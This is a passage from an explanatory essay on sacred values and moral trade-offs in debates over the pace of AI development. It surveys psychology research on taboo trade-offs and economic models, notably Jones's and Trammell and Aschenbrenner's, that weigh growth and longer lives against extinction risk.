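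Baron and Spranca also expected wishful thinking, or denying that any trade-off is necessary, and their five studies linked it to refusal to make trade-offs. Baron and Leshner later asked people to choose between cuts to two government programmes. When people protected both programmes, they said in 23 per cent of cases that such choices can always be avoided, compared with 12 per cent when they protected neither. This is a reason to examine carefully any claim that safety and progress never conflict, although such a claim may be true even if it is convenient.

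### The hospital administrator

The best-known experiment on taboo trade-offs appeared in 2000 in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, by Tetlock and four colleagues. Participants read about Robert, who runs a hospital and has to decide whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a new liver. In the taboo version, the transplant would cost a million dollars that the hospital could spend on better equipment and on salaries to attract good doctors. In the tragic version, there is only one liver, and an equally sick six-year-old needs it too. The researchers also varied what Robert chose and whether he decided quickly and easily or only after a great deal of time and thought.

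Participants thought better of Robert for deliberating at length when he had to choose between two boys, whichever boy he saved. They thought worse of him for deliberating at length when the choice was between Johnny and the money, even if he saved Johnny. They judged him most harshly when he chose the money after long thought.

The researchers call this reaction moral outrage, which includes a low opinion of the person, anger, and a wish to punish or avoid them. They also looked for moral cleansing, which is what people do to restore their sense of decency after merely thinking about a forbidden trade. Participants who had read the taboo version of the story about Robert were more willing to volunteer for a campaign to encourage organ donation.

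Suppose the head of an AI company spends a month weighing the revenue from a new model against the chance that it will help someone make a biological weapon, and then holds the model back. The experiment suggests that the public would think less of this person than of someone who held it back at once, although a month of thought might well lead to better decisions. It also suggests that they would respect someone who spent the month weighing the same risk against the lives of patients the model could save. Executives therefore have a reason to talk about patients even when they have mostly been thinking about revenue. People may, however, judge a stranger in a short story more harshly or more leniently than a real company whose products they use.

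### Three tests

Outrage alone is weak evidence that people treat a value as beyond trading, because they also get angry about things they would give up for enough in return. Researchers use more specific tests. Consequence insensitivity means judging something wrong even if it proves safe and beneficial. Quantity insensitivity means thinking a little of it is as bad as a lot. Universal application means thinking it is wrong everywhere, whatever the local opinion. Each test can be turned into a question about the pace of AI development.

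| Test | Question | Answer that points to a sacred value |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | Suppose we knew for certain that training more capable models this year would be safe and bring great benefits. Should governments still forbid it? | Yes |
| Quantity | Is it worse if ten companies train such models than if one does? | No |
| Universality | Would training them be wrong even in a country where everyone thought it was fine? | Yes |

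Supporters of acceleration should be asked the reverse questions. For instance, would it still be wrong for a government to impose a delay that was certain to prevent a disaster without sacrificing any cures or growth? Someone who says yes is probably defending the freedom to invent, and evidence about cures will not change their mind.

Lim and Baron asked about 230 students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States questions like these. The students judged 20 actions, such as logging untouched forests or exporting toxic waste to poorer countries. A value counted as protected if the student said that nobody should allow the action under any circumstances, however great the benefits. The students gave that answer 54.5 per cent of the time, with no significant difference between countries. The table compares their answers with those of students who opposed an action but would allow it for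 a large enough benefit.

| Statement | Agreed, among conditional opponents | Agreed, among absolute opponents |
|---|---|---|
| It is worse if twice as many people do this | 50% | 36% |
| This would be wrong even where everyone thought it fine | 62% | 87% |
| It is wrong to invest in a company or government that does this | 51% | 84% |
| People who say anyone needs to do this are just looking out for themselves | 60% | 85% |

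The result for quantity is the most informative. Absolute opponents felt more strongly about the actions, yet they were less likely to say that twice as much is worse. If they differed only in strength of feeling, they should have been more likely to say so. The last row is also relevant to arguments over AI, where each side accuses the other of being motivated by money. The accusation may be true, but it may also be a sign that the accuser treats the matter as beyond trading.

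To check for bluffing, Lim and Baron also asked whether it is all right to exaggerate one's opposition in public. Absolute opponents agreed only slightly more often than conditional ones (50 per cent against 43), and less often for nine of the 20 actions, so bluffing does not explain most of the refusals. But these students had nothing to bargain for. For a company, what it gives up is better evidence. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) mentions that Anthropic's limits on military uses of its models led to a public dispute with the Pentagon. Keeping to those limits even if it meant losing a large contract would be stronger evidence of a sacred value than any answer to a questionnaire.

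The question about consequences can mislead when the subject is the pace of AI. Someone who wants a halt only because AI might kill everyone will drop the objection when asked to assume that AI is safe, and will seem to have no sacred value. Yet they may refuse to trade human survival for anything. To find that out, a researcher has to leave the risk in place and ask whether any benefit could justify a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who both treat extinction as unacceptable, might both say no. That shared value would not explain their disagreement about AI, which is over whether it poses such a risk.

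### Moral opposition to AI

The question about consequences comes from research on genetically modified food. In *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, Scott, Inbar and Rozin found that 64 per cent of Americans opposed it, and that 71 per cent of these opponents were absolute, meaning that they wanted it prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". The same researchers give this wording in *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral* (2019). In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin reported higher proportions in Europe, where 87.4 per cent of opponents in Germany and 93.1 per cent in France were absolute.

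Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, including Inbar, have since applied the tests to AI in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*. They first analyzed press headlines from 2018 to 2024, 69,890 of them according to a summary in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence*. Headlines about AI used moral language about as much as headlines about modified food and vaccines, and the sharpest rise in moral language about AI came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. However, headlines show how journalists write, and readers may think differently.

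The team then surveyed representative samples of Americans about particular applications of AI. Depending on the application, between 6 and 44 per cent opposed it outright, and most opponents met all three tests. An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* names AI-generated art, AI companionship and legal AI as the applications for which most opponents disregarded risks and benefits. If most opponents of the least popular application disregard them, between 22 and 44 per cent of Americans would reject it however good its effects were. For the most popular application, the figure is at most 6 per cent.

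A single underlying factor best explained people's moral attitudes to the various AI applications. People who thought AI art was wrong tended to think AI lawyers were wrong too, more than one would expect if they judged each application on its own risks and benefits. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues interpret the factor as a general moral sentiment about AI, but general distrust of the companies that make AI might produce the same pattern.

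The people who moralised AI mostly explained their opposition in practical terms. This is a problem for any study that classifies disagreements by what people say. If someone says they object to AI because it makes mistakes, but would still object if it made none, an analysis of transcripts will record a factual disagreement. Podcast guests may know their own reasons better than most people do, but the finding is another reason to think the podcast study undercounts disagreements about values.

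The moral attitudes also predicted behaviour. The team returned to participants 75 and 573 days after the survey and gave them a task in which using AI would help them. A moralisation score one standard deviation higher in the survey, roughly the gap between an average person and someone at the 84th percentile, was associated with 42 per cent less use of AI. Because the survey came first, participants could not have invented the principle to justify avoiding AI in the task. A common cause, such as a long-standing belief that AI is unreliable, could still explain both.

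Critics doubt that the question about consequences measures what it is meant to. *No Absolutism Here* (2016) reanalysed the data on genetically modified food and found that the "absolutists" judged it by how harmful they thought it was. Perceived harm explained 30 times as much of the variation in their moral judgements as disgust did. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* argues that opponents simply think such food is unsafe and of little use. When asked to suppose the opposite, people who believe this may be unable to take the question seriously, so they tick the strongest answer available. The same could be true of people who think AI art is worthless theft.

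However, Inbar and colleagues report that opposition to modified food responded specifically to arguments that addressed the moral objections, which is hard to explain if the opposition came only from worries about safety. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) offer some support from a different method in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*. They asked 197 people to explain in their own words whether developers should build ten AI products, and what would change their minds. People who rejected a product appealed to rules, such as the need for a human being in certain roles, more often than people who accepted one. Most likely, some opponents hold absolute objections while others only sound as if they do, and the published percentages overstate the size of the first group.

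None of this research covers the pace of AI development. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) covers as many as 100 applications with a representative American sample of 589, but these too are uses of AI. A person may detest AI companions and have no opinion about when a laboratory should train its next model. Conversely, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* build AI for a living but worry about how fast it is developing. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to weigh safety against innovation, but not whether they would refuse to do so. So nobody knows how many people hold a sacred value about the pace of AI, and it would be a mistake to use the figure of 44 per cent as an estimate.

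### What each camp may hold sacred

A sacred value is easiest to imagine among supporters of restraint, many of whom would say that no amount of growth could justify gambling with human survival. Protected values also tend to forbid acts more strongly than omissions, which favours restraint. Baron and Leshner asked people about a vaccination programme that would save 1,000 children from an epidemic but kill 100 with the vaccine, and about seven similar choices involving rivers, forests and famine relief. The more of the values at stake people protected, the less harm they would accept causing in order to prevent a greater harm. Someone who thinks this way would see training a dangerous model as an act by the company, but would attribute the deaths of patients waiting for a cure to their diseases.

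But a sacred value can also require people to act. In another paper called *Protected Values*, Carmen Tanner and Douglas Medin gave people environmental scenarios and found that those with protected values preferred to act, and were more likely to feel a moral duty to do something than a prohibition on doing it. A doctor who has watched patients die of a disease that AI might cure could feel such a duty and see delaying AI as wrong. This doctor would treat the lives that medicine could save as sacred, and would refuse to compromise on accelerating AI.

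National freedom is the third candidate. Amodei's statement that authoritarian states must not build AI first has the form of a protected value, since he names nothing he would accept in exchange. But when he delayed his company's next model, he was prepared to give up a little of the American lead for a little safety. He also keeps building AI that he fears, so he accepts some risk for the sake of the lead. This suggests that in practice he weighs national freedom against safety. He may still be sincere, since Baron and Leshner say that people who act against a value may still hold it.

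Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. People who favoured the use of force in international affairs supported military AI more. Unexpectedly, so did people who saw AI as risky, perhaps because they thought their country would need it. Those who thought it morally unacceptable for machines to make life-and-death decisions opposed fully autonomous lethal force, but this principle did not make them oppose military AI in general. They seem to treat it as a limit on one act, much like Anthropic's own limits, which leaves them free to weigh costs and benefits everywhere else.

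### Turning money into lives

Tetlock (2003) reviewed the research on sacred values and concluded that people respond to taboo trade-offs with outrage but often give way when someone redescribes the trade as routine or tragic. An advocate of faster AI can therefore turn "safety against profit" into "lives against lives" by talking about patients the next model might help. The advocate does better to leave money out, since offering it can harden a refusal. To appeal to national advantage, the advocate can replace the company's profit with the country's freedom. To make the trade seem routine, the advocate can compare AI with cars, which every country allows although they kill people.

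Opponents can reverse the process by drawing attention back to money. Karpf points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and a decision that Amodei presented as a painful choice between safety and cures starts to look like a commercial one. Supporters of restraint can also recast the choice. If critics say that they would sacrifice prosperity to an unproven fear, they can answer that people have to be alive to benefit from prosperity.

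In the hospital experiment, Robert's million dollars would have bought equipment and doctors, which would presumably have saved other patients. The taboo version therefore also had lives on both sides, although Johnny was the only patient it named. An economist who points this out is correcting the description, not just using rhetoric. AI revenue may also save lives if it pays for medical research or work on safety.

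Describing the delay of an AI model as a trade of "lives against lives" is honest only if the delay costs lives. If the model will mostly write software and advertisements, the advocate is invoking patients it would do little to help. *From the Commercial to the Communal* (McGraw, Schwartz and Tetlock, 2012) studied similar reframing in the marketing of religion and medicines. AI companies that sell subscriptions and talk about curing cancer have the same incentive as a drug company to emphasize health over price.

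Recasting may also work less well on the people who care most. Tanner and Medin found that describing the same outcome in positive or negative terms changed the choices of people with few protected values but had no effect on people with strong ones. They did not test recasting a taboo trade-off as a tragic one, which changes what is at stake and not just the wording. But if their result carries over, recasting will mainly persuade people who were already willing to trade.

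### Whether refusing to trade is a mistake

The argument against treating a value as beyond trading starts from scarcity. A country cannot spend its whole budget on preventing extinction or curing disease, so somebody has to decide where to stop. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Lim and Baron cite, thought people who avoid trade-offs end up with policies that pursue too many goals and reach none. Baron and Leshner suspected that many refusals to trade are hasty generalisations. For example, someone who says no benefit could justify cutting down a rainforest may not have thought of a cure for malaria.

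Baron and Leshner tested whether people would keep to their absolute refusals after thinking harder about them. They interviewed 50 students about 13 actions, and 57 per cent of the answers were absolute refusals. The interviewer then asked the students to imagine benefits that would make the actions acceptable. They could do so for about half of the refusals but changed their answer for only a tenth. A later online experiment had more effect. Absolute refusals fell from 48 to 34 per cent on the questions for which participants had to look for counterexamples, and stayed the same on the others. Of 51 refusals challenged in that experiment, participants dropped 17. For another 16, they thought of a benefit that would justify the action but still refused, and for the other 18 they could think of none.

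Lower probabilities had a clearer effect. In one experiment, participants decided whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might kill a few people or wipe out a species. Some said that they would accept it only if there were no harm, or not even then. Yet when the benefit was certain, these participants approved it in 43 per cent of cases if the chance of harm was one in ten million, and in 7.5 per cent if it was one in ten. Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". If the participants had placed an infinite value on avoiding the harm, the lower probability should have made no difference, because a ten-millionth of infinity is still infinite.

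That may be too strong. The samples were small and mostly students, who had no personal stake in dams or wheat. In most of the counterexamples, people gave up some lives to save more lives, or one species to save several. A person who accepts such a trade has not put a price on life. They could consistently refuse to release a dangerous model for any amount of revenue but agree to release it if it would save more people than it endangered. And people who ignore a chance of one in ten million may just be rounding it down to zero, which doesn't show what they would do about a chance of 20 per cent.

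People who defend refusing to trade a value argue that a firm rule works better than case-by-case judgement when others have an interest in the outcome. If a government will waive its safety requirements for large enough benefits, every company that wants a waiver has a reason to promise large benefits, and nobody can check a promise about a model that does not yet exist. Companies have no such reason to exaggerate if the government never grants waivers.

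The other danger is gradual erosion, in which small risks accepted one at a time add up to a large one. If each new model adds a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the benefits may seem well worth it each time. But the total risk is about 1 per cent after ten models and nearly 5 per cent after 50, which the same people might have rejected at the start. Someone who adds up the risks in advance can avoid this without treating any value as beyond trading. But a company under pressure from its rivals may not do the sum, and outsiders can more easily check whether it has kept to a limit it promised never to cross.

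Philosophers have a related argument that people may be so bad at recognising when an exception to a rule is right that they do better to make none. Baron and Leshner trace this argument to John Stuart Mill's followers. Political terrorists, for example, nearly always believe their case is the exception, and hindsight has shown almost all of them to be wrong. A laboratory convinced that it alone can be trusted to build a dangerous system could be making the same mistake.

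Only some people refuse for these reasons. When Baron and Leshner offered the argument about unrecognisable exceptions as an answer, participants chose it in only 9 per cent of cases, while in 38 per cent they said they could not imagine any acceptable situation. More chose the fear of a slippery slope, 23 per cent in the experiment on government programmes and 25 per cent in the one on wheat. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) accepts that an absolute position on AI could be reasonable and asks whether the one people actually hold is reasonable.

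Whether a refusal to trade can be absolute depends on whether it concerns an act or a risk. A company can promise never to let its models fire weapons without a human decision, and keep that promise whatever happens. But nobody can keep a promise never to take any risk with human survival, because training a more capable model carries some risk and so does leaving it to a less careful rival. Someone who refuses to trade survival for anything else still has to judge which risk is smaller, and the refusal doesn't help them do that.

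## Weighing economic growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large a chance of human extinction would be worth taking for much faster economic growth. He works out how one might calculate a risk cutoff, the highest probability of catastrophe at which a given decision-maker would still go ahead. He wanted to find out which assumptions the answer depends on, and does not claim to know whether AI should be shut down.

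### Calculating a risk cutoff

Without AI, in Jones's main model, consumption per person (the goods and services each person uses) grows by 2 per cent a year for ever. With AI it grows by 10 per cent a year, but there is a one-off chance, δ, that everyone dies as soon as the technology is put to use. Jones adds up the wellbeing, or utility, of everyone alive now and later, giving less weight to later years, and counts being dead as zero. If this total is U, using AI is worth (1 − δ) × U(with AI), because there is anything to add up only if humanity survives. At the cutoff, δ*, the two options are equally good:

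(1 − δ*) × U(with AI) = U(without AI), so δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

The size of U depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists call the curvature of utility and write as γ. When γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. People with a high γ avoid gambles because they value the possible gain much less than the possible loss.

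Jones also needs to know how much life is worth relative to consumption, and takes this from the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, which is about the value American government agencies use. Spread over the 40 years a 40-year-old might still live, $10 million is $250,000 a year, or about six times what an average American consumes.

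With γ at 2 and today's consumption, c, set at 1, these assumptions make a person's yearly utility 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles and 6.75 if it doubles again, and it can never reach 7. Jones discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, net of births, and assumes that 1 per cent of people die each year, which makes an effective discount rate of 2 per cent. The rest is arithmetic:

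- A constant 7 a year, discounted at 2 per cent, is worth 7 / 0.02 = 350.
- Without AI, the 1/c term takes away 1 / (0.02 + 0.02) = 25, which leaves 325.
- With AI, the same term shrinks faster and takes away only 1 / (0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3, which leaves 341.7.
- The cutoff is 1 − 325 / 341.7, or 4.9 per cent.

The table below shows Jones's results under other assumptions. The row for γ = 1.01 approximates log utility, and the last column is for the case where AI makes consumption infinite immediately.

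| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

If growth is the only benefit counted, the cutoff is about one in three with log utility and falls steeply as γ rises. (Jones's July 2025 slides round the results for γ of 2 or 3 to "2% or less", but that fits only γ = 3.) When γ is 2, even infinite wealth hardly raises the cutoff, because utility is 6 today and cannot exceed 7.

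### Agreeing on the forecasts and disagreeing on the policy

Suppose everyone accepts that AI will bring 10 per cent growth, no medical progress and a 20 per cent chance of extinction. Someone with log utility would go ahead, and someone with a γ of 2 would refuse. Under the rule that favours restraint when d × L is greater than C, they agree on d, the chance of extinction, but differ on L, how bad extinction would be. If C, the loss from forgoing the growth, is set at 1, L is about 3 with log utility, 20 when γ is 2 and 53 when γ is 3.

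Economists estimate γ from how people behave. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, take 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics, which gives a cutoff of about 10 per cent in Jones's formula. But such estimates describe how people treat their own consumption. They do not settle the moral question of whether a government should use the same number when it risks everybody's life.

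The decision to run a risky AI can depend as much on the forecast risk as on the assumed utility function. In a simpler version of the model, society can run the AI for as many years as it likes, and each year adds 10 per cent to consumption and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction. Society should continue as long as the year's growth exceeds the chance of extinction multiplied by the value of a year of life, measured in multiples of annual consumption. That value starts at 6, so the first year brings a gain of 10 per cent and an expected loss of 6 per cent. With log utility, the value reaches 10, the point at which society should stop, only after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and have run a 33 per cent risk of extinction. With a relative risk aversion (γ) of 2, it reaches 10 after four and a half years and a 4 per cent risk. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, the first year's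 expected loss is 12 per cent, which exceeds the 10 per cent gain, so society should not start under either assumption.

### Why longer life changes the answer

If AI halves the death rate, life expectancy in the model doubles from 100 to 200 years, and even someone with a γ of 3 would accept a risk of extinction of about one in four. More consumption makes each year of life only a little better, by at most a sixth when γ is 2, while a longer life adds years that are each worth at least as much as a year today. Jones describes lower mortality as "in the same units" as extinction risk, because only a person's total chance of dying matters in the model, whether the cause is cancer or AI.

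Even a one-tenth cut in the death rate raises the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk in Jones's formula from 4.9 to 9.7 per cent when γ is 2. A forecast about medicine can therefore settle a disagreement that stems from different values. The people who split over a 20 per cent risk would all go ahead if they came to believe that AI would halve the death rate.

These high cutoffs apply only if the choice is between using AI now and never using it. Someone who would accept a 25 per cent risk rather than lose the cures altogether should still wait if ten years of work would reduce the risk to 5 per cent. Jones does not model this possibility but says that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further. Tom Houlden's extension of the model, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds the option of a pause. After Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025, the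 results favoured some pause in certain cases. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has separately modelled how long to wait.

### How much to spend on safety

Society can also pay to make AI less dangerous. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts by assuming that a life is worth $10 million. Avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the roughly $85,000 the American economy produces per person in a year. If the danger is spread over two decades, this would justify spending about 5 per cent of GDP a year, provided the money removes the risk.

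The sum looks less strange when compared with the response to Covid-19. The disease killed roughly 0.3 per cent of the people it threatened, and Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP, mostly by going out less and spending less. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as high as the risk from Covid-19 was. But the pandemic was short, and as Jones acknowledges, nobody has shown that 4 per cent was the right amount. People who stayed at home were also protecting themselves, whereas a company that pays the full cost of its safety research gets only a tiny share of the benefit. Jones thinks AI companies will therefore spend too little, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips and use the revenue for safety research.

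Jones built a model that allows for some of the money being wasted and places no value on future generations. In it, the risk is 1 per cent over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Jones then ran the model ten million times with different assumptions. In 65 per cent of the runs it was best to spend at least 1 per cent of GDP a year, and in 33 per cent it was best to spend nothing, usually because the risk was very low or the money achieved very little.

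The larger figures are hard to reconcile with the multiplication they started from. Jones's numbers imply that removing all of the avoidable risk is worth about 60 per cent of one year's GDP. Yet spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years would cost 158 per cent of one year's GDP and remove only two-thirds of that risk. The March 2025 version of the model appears to compare ten years of risk reduction with one year of cost. If it counted all ten years of cost, the baseline assumptions would justify no spending, and the 65 per cent figure would also fall.

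Spending 1 per cent of GDP a year on safety could still be worthwhile, because the baseline assumes that spending reduces risk very little. If spending that much for ten years removed half of the avoidable risk, it would cost 10 per cent of one year's GDP and, at Jones's value of life, bring benefits worth 30 per cent. But nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, as Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

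### Objections to the calculation

The value of a statistical life is estimated from small risks and may not extend to large ones. Taken literally, it implies that an average person would pay $10 million to escape certain death, which is more than they have, and would agree to be killed for the same sum, which hardly anyone would do. *The A.I. Dilemma* partly avoids this problem because it uses the figure only to set the value of a year of life today and relies on the curvature of utility for the rest. The problem affects the spending calculation more, because paying $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent risk already takes more than a year's income, and each further dollar is a greater loss than the one before.

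Even a perfect value for one life might not capture how bad extinction would be. Jones's models treat a 1 per cent chance that all 8 billion people die and the certain death of 80 million as equally bad, because each person has a 1 per cent chance of dying in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, because nobody would survive to rebuild or have children. Jones accepts that this could justify lower cutoffs.

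Counting future generations can either lower or raise the risk of extinction worth accepting. In the spending model, valuing one future generation as large as the present one raises the best budget from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of GDP. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones gives the future more weight by discounting it less. When AI brings infinite consumption but no medical gains and γ is 2, this lowers the cutoff from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because there is more to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because future people would live longer too. That would make a nine-in-ten chance of extinction acceptable, which most people who care about future generations would take as a reason to doubt the model. The 91 per cent figure depends heavily on the discount rate, which in this case is close to zero if AI is used. In a simpler example without discounting, where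 a fixed number of people are born each year, Jones finds that doubling the length of life justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that everyone shares the gains equally. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, a forum post, notes that the model assumes a planner makes a collective decision about AI by adding up everybody's welfare. But the gains from growth may go mostly to people who are already rich. With γ at 2, someone who consumes ten times the average has a utility of 6.9 and can gain at most another 0.1, while risking as many years of life as anyone else. Growth that reaches only such people would justify very little risk.

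Poorer people have more reason to accept a risk of extinction in exchange for growth. Someone who consumes the American average values a year of life at 6 times their annual consumption, while someone who consumes half as much values it at only 2.5 times theirs. If a year of AI brings 10 per cent growth and a 2 per cent chance of extinction, both gain 10 per cent of consumption, but the poorer person loses the equivalent of 5 per cent and the average person the equivalent of 12 per cent. Two people with the same risk aversion (γ) and the same forecasts can therefore want opposite policies because one is poorer.

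Finally, the inputs are guesses. Jones calls the annual risks of 1 and 2 per cent "completely made up". A cutoff is still useful, because it can be calculated without estimating the risk and shows which estimates would change the decision. The median estimates in the adversarial collaboration, 0.12 and 20 per cent, would lead to different decisions if the cutoff were 4.9 per cent, but to the same decision if it were 29 per cent.

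The 10 per cent growth rate is also a guess, which Jones chose to favour AI. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes his more recent view that AI will add only modestly to growth in the medium term. If AI raised growth from 2 to 3 per cent, the formula would give a cutoff of only 1.5 per cent with γ at 2. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, attributes the delay to "weak links", the tasks that machines cannot yet do and that hold up everything else. Weak links may also bring the dangers forward, ahead of most of the growth that was meant to justify the risk, because someone who uses AI to break into a virology laboratory needs to find only one weak point.

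### Growth as a route to safety

Jones's main model assumes that a world without advanced AI faces no risk of extinction. Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who now runs an investment firm, drop that assumption. If nuclear weapons and engineered viruses already threaten humanity, halting technological progress is dangerous too. Suppose a stage of technology lasts 50 years and carries a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, for a total risk of about 5 per cent. Passing through the stage twice as fast cuts the total risk to about 2.5 per cent, while staying in it forever makes a catastrophe practically certain.

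Faster growth helps in this way only if a safer stage lies ahead, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that wealth can bring one about. As people grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so they will pay more for safety. Risk then rises while a society is poor and keen to grow, and falls once it is rich enough to protect itself, so faster growth brings the safer period forward. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have found it in pollution.

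Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a γ of 1.5, growth of 2 per cent and a present risk of 0.1 per cent a year that starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity's chance of long-run survival is then about 65 per cent. A sudden leap in technology worth ten years of growth would skip a decade of risk and raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The gain is small, but the leap also raises consumption, so in this model there is no trade-off between survival and consumption.

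The argument depends on several conditions:

- **Curvature.** γ must be greater than 1. Otherwise people go on wanting consumption so much that spending on safety never catches up, and a catastrophe is certain in the end.
- **The source of the risk.** The danger must come mainly from having a technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call state risk. Transition risk comes from developing it. If each new experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the experiments sooner changes nothing, and if doing many at once is more dangerous than doing them in turn, faster growth can raise the total.
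- **Balance.** Protective technologies must speed up along with dangerous ones. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own examples, technology accelerates while safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, and the chance of long-run survival falls to zero.
- **Policy.** Governments must respond to growing wealth by buying more safety, at least eventually.

AI fits the second and third conditions badly. Much of the feared danger lies in training a system that nobody yet knows how to control, which is a transition risk. A race to build more capable models speeds up AI but not necessarily the methods for controlling it. In a forum discussion called *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, one commenter adds that hurrying past the peak in risk may not work if the peak is very high, and that spending a larger share of resources on safety could lower it without slowing growth.

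The condition about policy is also doubtful. In a comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, which discusses Aschenbrenner's earlier version of the model, Buck relays researcher Carl Shulman's objection that the model treats safety policy as a single decision by the whole world, weighing consumption against danger. Competing states and companies don't decide together, and each may leave safety to the others however rich it becomes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration could increase the risk if policy is far from the best available, and they cite Shulman and Elliott Thornley's view that it is.

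Danger may also make people less willing to pay for safety. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that people who expect extinction care less about the distant future, because they are less likely to have one, and so have less reason to invest in preventing extinction. If so, a society would be tempted to spend the least on safety near the peak of the curve, when the need is greatest.

Another early criticism now has less force. According to a forum *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's work, the 2020 model made risk depend on consumption, whereas the worst dangers plausibly come from technology. The 2024 version makes risk depend on technology, and the curve still appears if the conditions hold.

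Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a new version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), transition risk can put an upper limit on that rate. Growth can therefore be too fast as well as too slow, and the model does not show which side of the limit AI development is on. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, goes further than the argument allows when it concludes that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, since growth makes people safer in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

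Gan applies the distinction between the two kinds of risk to AI alone. Slowing down means living with dangerous models for longer, while the risk from each advance stays the same, so a delay helps only if laboratories use it to learn how to make models safer. Gan tests this in a scenario based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecasting group, in which development at full speed carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. If a laboratory instead put all its computing power into safety research first, then developed its models at the original pace while still using spare computing power for safety, the risk would fall to 8 per cent and customers would lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of services. That result assumes safety research is productive enough for the laboratory to keep within a monthly limit on risk without falling more than a year behind.

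## Weighing deaths during a delay against the risk to everyone alive

Jones found that people should accept far more risk from AI if it would also lengthen their lives, but his main model only compares using AI now with never using it. If waiting makes AI safer, policymakers have to weigh the lower risk against the deaths that happen in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day. If an AI could prevent all these deaths from the day of its launch, launching it six weeks later would lead to about 7 million more deaths. The number would be lower if the later launch delayed cures by less than six weeks. If it delayed them by only the two or three days that Lifland's group expected for dangerous capabilities, there would be at most about half a million more deaths.

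How large a safety gain would justify the deaths during a delay depends on whose interests matter. On the person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose matter. Extinction would then be terrible because it would kill about 8 billion people, but the absence of later generations would be no further loss. On the impersonal view, the good of possible future people whose existence depends on our choice matters too, so extinction would also destroy the value of all the lives that could have followed.

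Seven million people are about 0.09 per cent of everyone alive. On the person-affecting view, someone who simply counts deaths should accept 7 million only if the delay cuts the risk of extinction by at least 0.09 percentage points, or about one in 1,100. On the impersonal view, a cut millions of times smaller would be enough.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the impersonal argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He supposed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars, and that an advanced civilisation could support 10 billion people around each. On those assumptions, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives.

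Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should take priority over speed, even though this seems like an overwhelming argument for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of what they could support, whereas extinction wastes all of it. Since one per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, he reckoned that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a six-week delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by about one in nine billion.

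This assumes that nothing else destroys humanity in the meantime. If the yearly risk of that is 0.1 per cent, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, a 50-year delay has to reduce the risk from AI by nearly 5 percentage points just to offset the risk of waiting. So a long delay can be a mistake even on the impersonal view.

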